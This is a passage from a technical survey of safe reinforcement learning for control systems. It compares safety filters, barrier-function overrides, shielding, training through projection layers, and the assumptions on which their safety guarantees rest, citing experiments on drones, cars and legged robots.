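Two small tasks are not enough to settle the question. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six, and both tasks reward staying near a point well inside the safe set, so an action that moves the system away from the boundary usually helps the task too. This would not be true of the lane-keeping task, where the reference path leaves the lane. The main comparison also used a training rule that suited projection poorly. Projection improved considerably when training penalized each correction. Masking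 could use only boxes, which fit the quadrotor's admissible set badly.

Stolz and colleagues later compared masking with random replacement on four tasks. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better.

| Task | Share of actions allowed | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −60 | −20 | 19 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
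| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 25% | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

Masking did much better than replacement on two tasks and about as well on the quadrotors, so the earlier result was partly due to the crude mask. Stolz and colleagues suggest, from the first three tasks, that masking has the advantage when the allowed set is not too small. However, the largest gap was on the walking task, which had the smallest set. The constraint there was a fixed limit on the robot's total power rather than a safety condition, so the result is weak evidence about sets that change from state to state. Compared with no mask, training on the walking task took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask, 2.7 times with the ray mask and 2.5 times with replacement. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower, too slow to train.

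*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares projection, which Stolz and colleagues did not test, with the ray mask for learners that compute gradients through a simulator. Plain projection slowed learning more than the ray mask did, because it blocks the gradient in the direction of the correction. With an extra training term for inadmissible proposals, projection matched unfiltered training, while the ray mask improved less. The ranking therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. No comparison so far covers good versions of all three types on a demanding machine.

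### Overrides when exact projection is intractable

The quadratic program requires dynamics that are linear in the action. Aircraft dynamics are nonlinear in the action because drag grows with the square of lift and the effect of lift depends on the sine and cosine of the bank angle. Finding the nearest admissible action can then take too long for real-time control. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) tested how much a correction that requires less computation reduces performance.

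In their flight task, a simulated aircraft followed waypoints while staying between 15 and 20 m/s, within pitch limits and above 400 metres. In their driving task, a car kept its speed up on a two-lane road by changing lanes around slower traffic. They derived each task's barrier function from a safe manoeuvre. The aircraft levels its wings, holds its speed and raises its nose, and the car brakes at a fixed rate while steering parallel to the road. As with a backup CBF, each manoeuvre is always admissible inside its safe set.

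They compared three overrides:

- BF Single executes the safe manoeuvre whenever the nominal action is inadmissible, so it is a replacement filter.
- BF Line searches along the straight line from the nominal action to the safe manoeuvre for the closest admissible action.
- BF Lag trains a neural network to approximate the projection, then uses line searches because the network's output may itself be inadmissible.

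A line search only has to test candidate actions, so K(x) need not be convex. The result is always admissible, though it may not be the nearest admissible action.

None of the overrides led to a violation. In the flight task, each rival algorithm without a barrier function had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes during training. The three overrides earned nearly the same reward on this task, slightly less than TRPO trained without a safety constraint. Some loss of reward was unavoidable because the researchers deliberately placed some waypoints that the aircraft could not reach without exceeding its pitch limits.

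In the driving task, BF Lag earned more reward than BF Single, which still matched the best competing method. But BF Single needed much less computation. In the aircraft task, each training round took 19.9 seconds with BF Single and 34.5 with BF Lag. In the driving task, the times were 25.5 and 77.1 seconds. These results suggest that a valid barrier function matters more than an exact projection, at least when the policy trains with the override in place. Both tasks were simulated, and the filter used the simulator's exact dynamics.

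### Abrupt interventions

A common complaint about filters is that they interrupt the machine's motion. Zhao and colleagues warn that correcting each action separately can produce jerky output. Oh and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the machine chattered between the policy's actions and the filter's. An emergency stop also causes a delay, because the machine has to start moving again.

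Training with the filter may reduce the problem. In a flight task, Squires and colleagues found that BF Single made the largest corrections but intervened least often, and its actions varied the least. They suspect that the policy had learned to avoid states that trigger the override.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead correct the action earlier. Their policy chooses a movement that lasts several control steps. At each step, a filter checks whether the robot could continue for one more step and then stop without touching anything, wherever the obstacles might move. This check can allow a movement to begin and then force an emergency stop halfway through. The researchers therefore also test the complete movement, followed by a stop, before the robot starts it.

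If the movement fails this test, one version of the method tries random alternatives. The other shortens the movement, looking for the longest collision-free part of the straight path. If neither finds a movement that passes, the robot executes a neutral action, such as staying still. The original filter still runs underneath, so a failure of the extra layer does not affect safety.

The team trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets near a moving person. With the original filter alone, emergency stops occurred in 2.5% of the policy's steps, or ten times in a full 400-step episode. Either version of the early correction reduced this to about 0.25%. The version that used random alternatives did not reduce performance, while the one that shortened movements reduced it slightly. They also ran the trained policies on a real arm, where the early corrections made its path smoother.

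On four navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, shortening the movement greatly reduced emergency stops and slightly reduced reward. Random alternatives helped less because the search often found none that passed. The counts include only emergency stops, not the changes the extra layer makes to the policy's actions. Early correction therefore makes interventions gentler, but these results do not show that the policy needs less correction.

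### Recovery-based shielding

The term "shield" often refers to a replacement filter, especially one that hands control to a backup controller. Model predictive shielding, described earlier, needs a known model to check that the backup controller can still recover the system. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the model while the machine operates. It starts with a linear backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is known to keep the system. It predicts the system's motion with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions.

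At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the policy's action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps. The prediction at each future step is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup controller's known set, the shield allows the policy's action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The designer chooses the tolerated chance of failure per step, which adds up over the run. A tolerance of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps guarantees at least a 90% chance of a safe run, provided that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

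Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data, but by the end there were none on any task. On seven tasks, the method's return was the highest, or tied for the highest, among the perfectly safe methods. Two of the methods it was compared with were versions of model predictive shielding that used the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

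Safety reduced the reward on some tasks. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded policy scored 31 points. A Lagrangian method scored 171, but only 81% of its runs were safe. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the robot never fell and received the full 1,000 points for staying upright. However, the shield replaced every action the learned policy chose, because the linear backup controller could recover from too few states.

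## Training a policy through a safety filter

Adding a filter to a finished policy usually lowers performance, because the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to change. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone, without a filter, to fly a figure of eight. The drone then scored 222 out of a possible 250 points without a filter and 200 with one. A policy trained with the filter in place can adapt to it, but the filter also hides some of the consequences of the actions the policy proposes, which can slow or even stop learning.

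### Two places for the filter

At each control step, the policy maps the current state x to a nominal action u = π(x), the filter turns u into the executed action F(x, u), and the machine moves to its next state x′. The learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the machine or as part of the policy. Hannah Markgraf and colleagues compare the two designs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

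In the first design, the filter is part of the environment. The algorithm needs no changes. It records nominal actions, and its critic learns their values:

Q(x, u) = r(x, F(x, u)) + γ Q(x′, π(x′)).

The critic has no direct information about the filter and must learn its effect from experience.

The second design makes the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic now values the executed action v = F(x, u):

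Q(x, v) = r(x, v) + γ Q(x′, F(x′, π(x′))).

To improve a deterministic policy, the algorithm has to work out how a small change in the network's parameters θ would change the executed action. It therefore differentiates through the filter:

∇J = E[ ∇_θ π(x) · ∇_u F(x, u) · ∇_v Q(x, v) ].

The middle factor is the filter's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the executed action with respect to the nominal action. Standard software can compute it when the filter is a quadratic program. In the first design, the gradient does not include this factor and is ∇_θ π(x) · ∇_u Q(x, u).

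Some methods mix the two designs by training the critic on executed actions while choosing the nominal action with the highest critic value. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron point out that whenever the filter intervenes, the policy relies on the critic's estimates for actions that never appear in the critic's training data. The mixture also made their training about six times slower, because the critic's update requires solving a QP for every next action.

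### Action aliasing

Suppose a machine has two inputs and the barrier condition is 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≥ 5. The nominal action (0, 0) falls short by 5, so the projection adds 5 × (3, 4)/25 and the machine executes (0.6, 0.8). The nominal action (−3, −4) falls short by 30, so the projection adds (3.6, 4.8) and the machine again executes (0.6, 0.8). The projection sends every nominal action on the half-line from (0.6, 0.8) through (0, 0) and (−3, −4) to this same point, an effect called action aliasing. The machine moves the same way and earns the same reward each time, so the learner cannot discover that (0, 0) is much closer to being admissible than (−3, −4).

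For example, suppose the best action is (3, 4), well inside the admissible set, and the reward is −½‖v − (3, 4)‖². The policy currently proposes (0, 0).

In the first design, an accurate critic assigns the value −8 to every point on the half-line, including (0, 0) and (−3, −4). The critic's gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the policy stays there, even though an admissible action has a reward of 0. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

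In the second design, the critic evaluates the executed action (0.6, 0.8), where its gradient is (2.4, 3.2). This points straight at the best action. But the gradient must pass through the filter's Jacobian, which for this constraint is

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² = [ 0.64 −0.48 ; −0.48 0.36 ], with a = (3, 4).

Multiplying this matrix by (2.4, 3.2) gives (0, 0). The matrix has rank one instead of two because it preserves changes along the boundary of the admissible set and removes changes across it. The policy therefore gets stuck at the same place, but for a different reason.

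Learning along the boundary still works in both designs. If the best action were (3.8, 3.4), the proposal would move from (0, 0) to (0.8, −0.6) and stop there, with (1.4, 0.2) as the executed action. A machine with a single input has no direction along the boundary. For the car 20 metres from the wall, the filter turns every proposal above −1.8 m/s² into −1.8, so the whole gradient vanishes. With two inputs, the gradient also vanishes at a corner where two constraints bind at once.

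Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing should do less harm in the first design. The critic is flat only if it is accurate, and a neural network fitted to data from both sides of the boundary rarely reproduces a perfectly flat region. Any remaining slope may lead the policy toward better actions. The second design lacks this advantage because the algorithm computes the Jacobian directly, so the missing direction is absent from every update.

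### Where the designs agree and where they differ

Despite these differences, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal values. A given network executes the same actions and earns the same return in both. Any safe policy is available in both, since a policy in the filtered environment can propose the safe actions directly. The choice of design therefore affects how well the learner searches, but not the best return it could find.

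For one group of algorithms even the search is identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) draws its actions at random from the policy, and its critic estimates V(x), the value of a state rather than of an action. Each update multiplies ∇log π(u|x) by an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, which the algorithm builds from terms of the form

r + γV(x′) − V(x).

These terms are the same whether the outcome is attributed to the nominal or the executed action. The second design also uses π(u|x), the probability of the nominal action, because projection concentrates probability on the boundary and the resulting distribution of executed actions has no general formula. Gros and colleagues showed that using the nominal action's probability gives a correct gradient on average. If both designs start from the same parameters, all their later updates are therefore the same.

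The designs differ when the policy is deterministic. Markgraf and colleagues tested them with TD3, whose policy proposes a single action in each state, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a planar quadrotor in place, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They also tested remedies for aliasing.

In the first design the remedy is to subtract a penalty w‖u − F(x, u)‖² from the reward. In the numerical example, (0, 0) then loses w points and (−3, −4) loses 36w, so the critic slopes toward the admissible set again. A reward penalty cannot repair the second design, because its effect would have to pass through the same deficient Jacobian. The learner instead needs a training term that bypasses the filter. One option is to add the squared correction at the current step to the policy's loss. Markgraf and colleagues propose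 another, a second critic that estimates the total of present and future penalties:

Q_pen(x, u) = w‖u − F(x, u)‖² + γ Q_pen(x′, π(x′)).

The table shows the average return after training with TD3, where higher is better. For each remedy, it lists the best result among four values of w.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With correction loss | With penalty critic |
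|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the second design did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, partly because some of its training runs never converged. Both of its remedies helped on all four tasks. In a statistical comparison, at least one of them always matched or beat the first design with a penalty. However, choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results overstates how well the remedies work. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 in the obstacle task.

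The better remedy for the second design depends on whether the best action lies inside the admissible set or on its boundary. The correction loss pulls a proposed action toward the boundary and falls to zero there, so it cannot push the policy further inside. The penalty critic also counts later corrections, which can make an interior action preferable. It did better on the balancing and building tasks, where safer actions mostly also perform better. The correction loss, which is simpler, was enough in the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs along the boundary.

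The reward penalty in the first design had mixed results. On the quadrotor, it cut the filter's interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. On the pendulum, the unpenalised policy hardly ever triggered the filter, so the penalty had little to reduce, and the largest penalty lowered the return to −45.5. With A2C, even a small penalty raised the pendulum's return from −177 to −33. The penalty is meant to reduce interventions, but in the obstacle task with A2C, the largest penalty lowered the return from −19 to −56 while interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode.

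In the second design, differentiating through the projection also multiplied training time by 3.6 to 12.5, with the largest slowdowns on the quadrotor and building tasks. For most purposes, it makes sense to start with the first design and switch to the second only if the policy learns poorly with the first.

### Barrier filters as a layer of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) implements the second design for a barrier filter. Its QP allows for an unknown disturbance, whose likely range is estimated with Gaussian processes. The learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards randomness to keep its actions partly random. Both its critic and its policy use the executed action.

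They compared this layer with the same filter as part of the environment, and with a version that adds RL-CBF's second network, which learns to reproduce past corrections. None of the methods violated a constraint. When a wheeled robot had to steer around circular obstacles, all of them found a good policy, and the differentiable layer learned only slightly faster. On a version of Cheng and colleagues' five-car task, the layer learned much faster. The filter can brake or accelerate the learner's car sharply when a neighbour comes close. If the filter is part of the environment, these corrections act like sudden changes in the dynamics, which are hard for the critic to learn.

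Emam and colleagues report that several runs on the car task with the plain filter in the environment never produced a useful policy. They report this failure only for the version without RL-CBF's second network, which suggests that absorbing past corrections helps. Cheng and colleagues' experiments had left that question open.

These results seem to conflict with those of Markgraf and colleagues, who found the plain second design worse on most tasks. The difference may come from the algorithms, though neither paper tests this explanation. A TD3 policy proposes one action per state, and if that action is inadmissible, the gradient loses a direction. SAC averages over random proposals, and the admissible ones keep their full gradient.

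A policy trained through a filter also adapts to the constraints present in training. Emam and colleagues' critic learned low values around the training obstacles, which misled the robot when the obstacles were in new places. Their modular version omits the filter's correction when estimating the value of the next state, so the critic learns the task as if there were no obstacles, while the filter still protects the robot. In 200 new obstacle layouts, the modular version reached the goal 63% of the time, compared with 17% for the ordinary version. A policy trained without obstacles or a filter reached it 81% of the time. On a planar quadrotor, the gap between the modular and ordinary versions was smaller, at 69% against 52%.

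With a single constraint, the projection has a closed form, so the layer needs no solver and takes little compute. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use a closed-form layer on a simulated four-legged robot. Their constraint has no proof of safety because it comes from a learned critic, which predicts whether the robot will avoid failure over the next several steps. They also add a training term to encourage the policy to need fewer corrections. The robot failed less often under noise, pushes and changes of terrain than one trained on varied conditions without a filter, or one with a learned barrier that looks only one step ahead.

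### Evidence on penalising corrections

In principle, a penalty on corrections does not change the best achievable return, because for any deterministic policy that relies on the filter, another policy can propose the corrected actions itself, behave identically and incur no penalty. With random exploration, however, even a policy that aims exactly at the boundary is penalized. If its noise has standard deviation σ across the boundary, half of its proposals need correcting, and the expected penalty is wσ²/2 per step. The learner can reduce this penalty by aiming further inside the boundary, and a larger w makes it move its aim further.

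Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty on their simulated drone. They used a predictive filter that plans 20 steps ahead, rather than a barrier function. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted region, so the drone could not follow it exactly. They studied three changes to training, separately and together: filtering the actions, penalising corrections, and starting each episode from a state that the filter can certify as safe. Combining all three gave the best return and the fewest violations during training.

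The next table compares this combination, for several penalty weights, with unfiltered training. Every policy flew with the filter in the final test. The input change measures how jerky the control signal was.

| Training, from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Return (maximum 250) | Input change | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty on violations | 210 | 4.7 | 67% |
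| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The filter makes training much safer, and the remaining violations occurred because it used slack. It raises the return by only 4 points over a well-chosen violation penalty, with standard deviations of about 14. Raising the correction penalty makes the flight smoother, but beyond a certain point it lowers the return, as one would expect of a learner that retreats from the boundary.

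When trained with the filter, the drone also passed 200 points in 40% of the steps that standard training needed. Each step took about five times as long to compute, however, so reaching that score in simulation took longer overall. Needing fewer steps would matter more on real hardware, where experience is slow and expensive to collect. A barrier filter would usually need less computation than a predictive one.

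*Safety Filtering While Training* also tested its policies on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. The policies were trained in a detailed simulation of the drone and its onboard software, then flown five times each. The policy trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for naive training, which used no filter or penalty, and 312 for training with only a violation penalty. The filter and correction penalty clearly beat naive training but hardly improved on the score from a good violation penalty, which also produced smoother flights. They did reduce violations during training to 6% of steps, from 48% with naive training and 14% with the violation penalty. Those violations all occurred in simulation, so the experiment does not show how safe training on the real drone would be.

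In Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's experiments, the penalty determined whether the policy learned. They trained SAC with a barrier filter in the environment on two CartPole tasks, with five random seeds each. Four of the ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136.

The measurements closely match the theory of the flat critic. The cart's only input is the force that pushes it. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to one executed action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. The critic did not show the helpful inaccuracy that Markgraf and colleagues describe. Once it became flat, the policy received no gradient and kept producing the same uninformative experience.

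Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron then subtracted 0.3 times the squared correction from the reward, measuring each correction as a fraction of half the action range. All four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137 and no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partially. They chose the weight of 0.3 on CartPole and used it unchanged on their other tasks. It is not comparable with the weights in the drone study, which apply to corrections in physical units.

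The penalty did not fully fix the mixed design, whose critic was trained on executed actions. One of its ten CartPole runs still stalled at a return of 31 and broke a constraint in 92% of its test episodes. On the six quadrotor and walking tasks, the choice of critic made little difference.

### Does a filter limit the final return?

Slow or stalled runs have given filters a reputation for limiting what a policy can learn. Yet a perfect filter does not lower the best return that a safe policy can earn. Oh and colleagues prove this in a theorem that rests on four assumptions:

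- The largest safe set is closed and not empty, and the dynamics and rewards are mathematically well behaved. The system may be random, but every possible next state must be in the set. If noise can push the machine into danger from anywhere, however rarely, the set is empty and the theorem does not apply.
- Every training episode starts inside this set.
- The dynamics and the reward do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
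- A perfect filter exists and stays fixed. A filter that refits its model during training, as RL-CBF's does, does not meet this condition while it is changing.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever actions the policy proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem, because the filtered problem is an ordinary one with fixed dynamics. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the policy runs through the same filter.

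The proof of the third part compares two equations for the optimal value. Let K*(x) be the set of actions that a perfect filter permits. The filter's possible outputs are exactly the members of K*(x), so

max over u in U of [ r(x, F(x, u)) + γE V(x′) ] = max over v in K*(x) of [ r(x, v) + γE V(x′) ].

The left side defines the best value in the filtered environment, and the right side defines the best value among safe policies. Each equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

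The perfect filter is the most demanding assumption, because most barrier filters block some safe actions. The same argument works with a smaller set K(x) in place of K*(x), but then the learner can reach only the best policy that the cautious filter allows, however long it trains. In Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping task, for example, the learned backup controller's larger safe set nearly halved the sideways error.

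Stalled learning is consistent with the theorem's claim about the best policy, which doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find that policy quickly or at all. In the example with 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≥ 5, the best policy proposes (3, 4), and the filter lets it pass. The critic is correctly flat between (0, 0) and (−3, −4), since the two actions are equally good when the filter is in place. Learning stalls because the algorithm searches by following the critic's gradient, which is zero there. An algorithm that kept a finite table of actions and tried each of them repeatedly would eventually find the best one in the table. The convergence part of the theorem requires this kind of repeated exploration, since it assumes that the algorithm's usual conditions on step sizes and exploration also hold in the filtered problem. A neural network that has stopped receiving a gradient does not meet those conditions.

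Oh and colleagues tested two safety filters on a simulated two-wheeled car with 40 or 72 observed variables, depending on the task. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it drove fast around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters replaced a rejected action with one from a learned fallback policy. One filter simulated the fallback policy's future path before accepting an action and had no safety violations during training, over five random seeds per task. The other used a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO. The filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of both unfiltered methods.

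Replacement aliases actions more severely than projection does, because every rejected proposal in a given state leads to the same fallback action. SAC still learned well, so aliasing does not always stall learning. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter achieved a clearly higher return than unfiltered SAC. A filter can only remove options, so the unfiltered learner must have stopped short of its own best policy, perhaps because it spent much of its training hitting the wall. The experiments are better evidence that a filter can help a learner search than that the theorem holds, because neither filter was perfect and the best possible return on these tasks is unknown.

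## What the safety guarantee assumes

A filter can only protect a learner if it is right about which actions are safe. The proof that it is right is short and correct, so any failure has to come from one of its premises. For a digital controller, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every harmful state has h < 0, and the machine starts with h ≥ 0.
2. At every control step, some available action satisfies the barrier condition with its margin, and the filter finds one.
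3. The model overestimates the next value of h by no more than the margin.
4. The controller knows the true state.
5. The machine stays safe between one control step and the next.
6. The actuators carry out the command, and the machine still behaves like the one the engineers modelled.

It follows that the machine never reaches a harmful state. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron prove the central step in one line. Without slack, the predicted value of h is at least (1 − η)h(x_k) + ρ, where ρ is the margin. If the prediction is too high by at most ρ, then

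h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_k) + ρ − ρ = (1 − η)h(x_k).

The premises must hold at every step. If one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, then about 63% of 1,000-step runs contain at least one failure. A single failure does little harm when h is large, but it may cause a violation when h is near zero. The second premise depends on building a valid barrier function. The others depend on the designer's foresight, the model, the sensors, the clock and the hardware.

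### Harms without a barrier condition

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested their filter on six simulated tasks, two with a cart and pole and four with quadrotors. The benchmark limits every state variable, including velocities, angles and rotation rates. For the quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, the filter had conditions only for altitude and yaw when holding a position, and only for the altitude floor when following a path.

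The paper's main method, soft actor-critic trained through the filter, broke none of the limits the filter protects in 250 test episodes on each of the six tasks. But it broke unprotected limits on 6.3% of steps when holding a position in three dimensions and on 12.6% when following a path, close to the rates for the same algorithm without a filter. Learners trained with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier broke no limits on either task, because their cost function covered every limit.

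Adding barrier conditions helped only a little. With extra conditions on yaw and pitch, the path-following quadrotor still broke some limit on 8.1% of steps, and its return fell from 213 to 200. A condition on forward speed failed, with 21% of episodes breaking a protected limit. Keeping the original filter and adding a Lagrange multiplier for all the limits worked better. This reduced violations to 0.0% on both tasks and lowered the return by 4 points on one and 9 on the other. The multiplier controls only the average cost, so the additional limits have weaker protection than the altitude floor. Neither method helps with a harm that the designer never thought of.

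### Margins for model error

One way to set the margin is to learn the model's error with a Gaussian process. Cheng and colleagues record the difference between each observed next state and the model's prediction. For a new state, the Gaussian process gives an expected error μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near recorded states and larger elsewhere. The filter corrects the prediction by μ and tightens the condition by kσ. Suppose a drone must stay above 1 metre, and the expected error puts it 2 centimetres below the model's prediction at the end of the step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With k = 2, the filter subtracts 4 centimetres from the predicted altitude.

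This method assumes that σ is the right size, and the calculation of σ depends on how smoothly the error is assumed to vary between states. If the error changes abruptly somewhere the drone has not yet flown, σ may be too small there. Setting k = 2 gives about 95% confidence at a single state, but safety over a whole run requires the bound to hold at every state the drone visits, which generally takes a larger k.

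Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a group of neural networks trained on recorded data before learning starts. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the data cover the states the policy will visit. Its margin averages the networks' estimates of random noise but leaves out how much the networks disagree. Disagreement is the usual sign of an unfamiliar state, so the margin may be too small where the model is least accurate.

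A worst-case bound makes no assumption about probabilities. Emam and colleagues assume that the unknown disturbance lies in a known set, and they tighten the safety condition enough to withstand the most harmful disturbance in that set. If the set is a box or another shape with flat sides, the filter only has to check the corners. Suppose an unknown slope can change the acceleration of the car approaching the wall by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. At 20 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the required braking then rises from 1.8 to 2.3 m/s². The guarantee covers every disturbance in the set, however it varies, but the set has to be known. Emam and colleagues estimate it using Gaussian processes with k = 2, so in practice their bound depends on the same statistical assumption.

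A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance as it happens. It predicts the machine's state and treats any difference from the measured state as a disturbance, which the filter takes into account. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) assumes that the disturbance changes no faster than a known rate, which limits the error in the estimate. This assumption holds for a steady wind but may fail for a sudden shove. The paper also combines the observer with a neural network that learns the repeatable part of the model's error.

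A test of the learned correction and the observer used a small racing car that drove back and forth in a 4.2-metre square with a hazard in the middle. The policy was first trained in a simulator and continued learning on the real car. The average number of safety violations was 146.1 without a barrier function, 7.33 with only the learned correction, 2.60 with only the observer and 2.07 with both. The observer accounted for most of the improvement over the learned correction alone, but using both still did not prevent every violation.

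Any safety guarantee requires some knowledge of the system. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that if the drift f is completely unknown, no controller can guarantee safety from a single observation of the state. At the boundary of the safe set, the drift could be pushing the state outward at any speed, and one observation does not show how fast. A short history shows how fast the state is changing under the last action, and the paper's method uses this to guarantee safety without learning f. However, it requires knowing the directions in which the inputs act and rough bounds on their strength, and the inputs must be able to push every state variable directly. The method therefore does not apply to the car, whose brakes directly change its speed but not its position.

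### How a margin can fail on a trained policy

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron use a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system with linear equations by adding variables. Their variables, z, are the original state, a constant and dozens or hundreds of bump-shaped functions, each of which is large near one particular state and small elsewhere. A least-squares fit finds matrices A and B for which the next z is close to Az + Bu, where u is the control input. A weighted sum of many bumps can approximate a curve, so the model can represent nonlinear motion. Altitude is one of the variables in z, so an altitude limit gives a barrier condition that is linear in u, and the filter remains a quadratic program.

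The data came from running a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions, and the margins were chosen to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out data. On new episodes of the same policy, the margins covered 94 to 96% of errors. Coverage was much lower on other trained policies. The median was 31% for the task of following a path in three dimensions, and for one quadrotor policy the margins covered only 3% of steps. Coverage was lower for policies whose actions differed more from those of the policy that supplied the data.

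The cause was a lack of variety in the data. The actions had a standard deviation of about 0.11, while the added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the state determined about 97% of the variance in the actions. A model fitted to such data cannot separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy chose it.

Suppose all the data about a car come from a driver who always sets the acceleration u to −0.5v, where v is the current speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the true rule for the next speed is v + 0.1u, which in these data always equals 0.95v. But the rule 0.9v − 0.1u also gives 0.95v. Both rules fit the data perfectly, although the second implies that braking makes the car go faster. Nobody would notice the error until a different policy drove the car. The quadrotor model contained an error of this kind. Its estimates of how the four motors affect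 vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so one motor appeared to push the wrong way.

Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 reduced these errors to between −25% and +12%. The table shows how coverage changed when Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron refitted the models with more varied data and corrected the handling of angles.

| Task, from Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron | Median coverage, little variety | Median coverage, more variety | Worst policy, more variety |
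|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, holding position | 72% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 54% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, holding position | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 31% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 23% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 18% | 53% | 2% |

Recalculating the margins on a new policy's data without refitting the model also restored coverage, but it was a poor substitute for improving the model. The margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, which left the actuators too little room to satisfy the altitude conditions.

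Low coverage does not always lead to violations, because an error matters only if the chosen action barely satisfies the condition. On the quadrotor tasks, the main method chose such actions on at most 3% of steps. The walking and running robots had a speed limit that conflicted with their reward, and they operated near it on 69% and 99% of steps. For these robots, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also adjusted the margin during training. Each error outside the margin widened it by 0.95 of a small unit, and each error inside narrowed it by 0.05 of that unit, so it settled where about 5% of errors fell outside. The walking robot broke its speed limit on 31.9% of steps with a fixed margin and 2.4% with the adjusted one. For the running robot, the figures were 72.3% and 0.0%.

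### Errors in the measured state

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* points out that most methods for handling model error still assume the controller knows the true state. In practice, it estimates the state from cameras, motion sensors or wheel rotations. Suppose the car's distance reading may be off by up to 0.5 metres and its speed reading by up to 0.2 m/s. For readings of 20 metres and 10 m/s, the worst case is 19.5 metres and 10.2 m/s, which raises the required braking from 1.8 to about 2.2 m/s².

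*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) defines a barrier function that requires an action that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. Such an action may not exist, even if the ordinary barrier function is valid. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combine this requirement with a backup controller and demonstrate the method on a Segway that estimates its state with a stereo camera.

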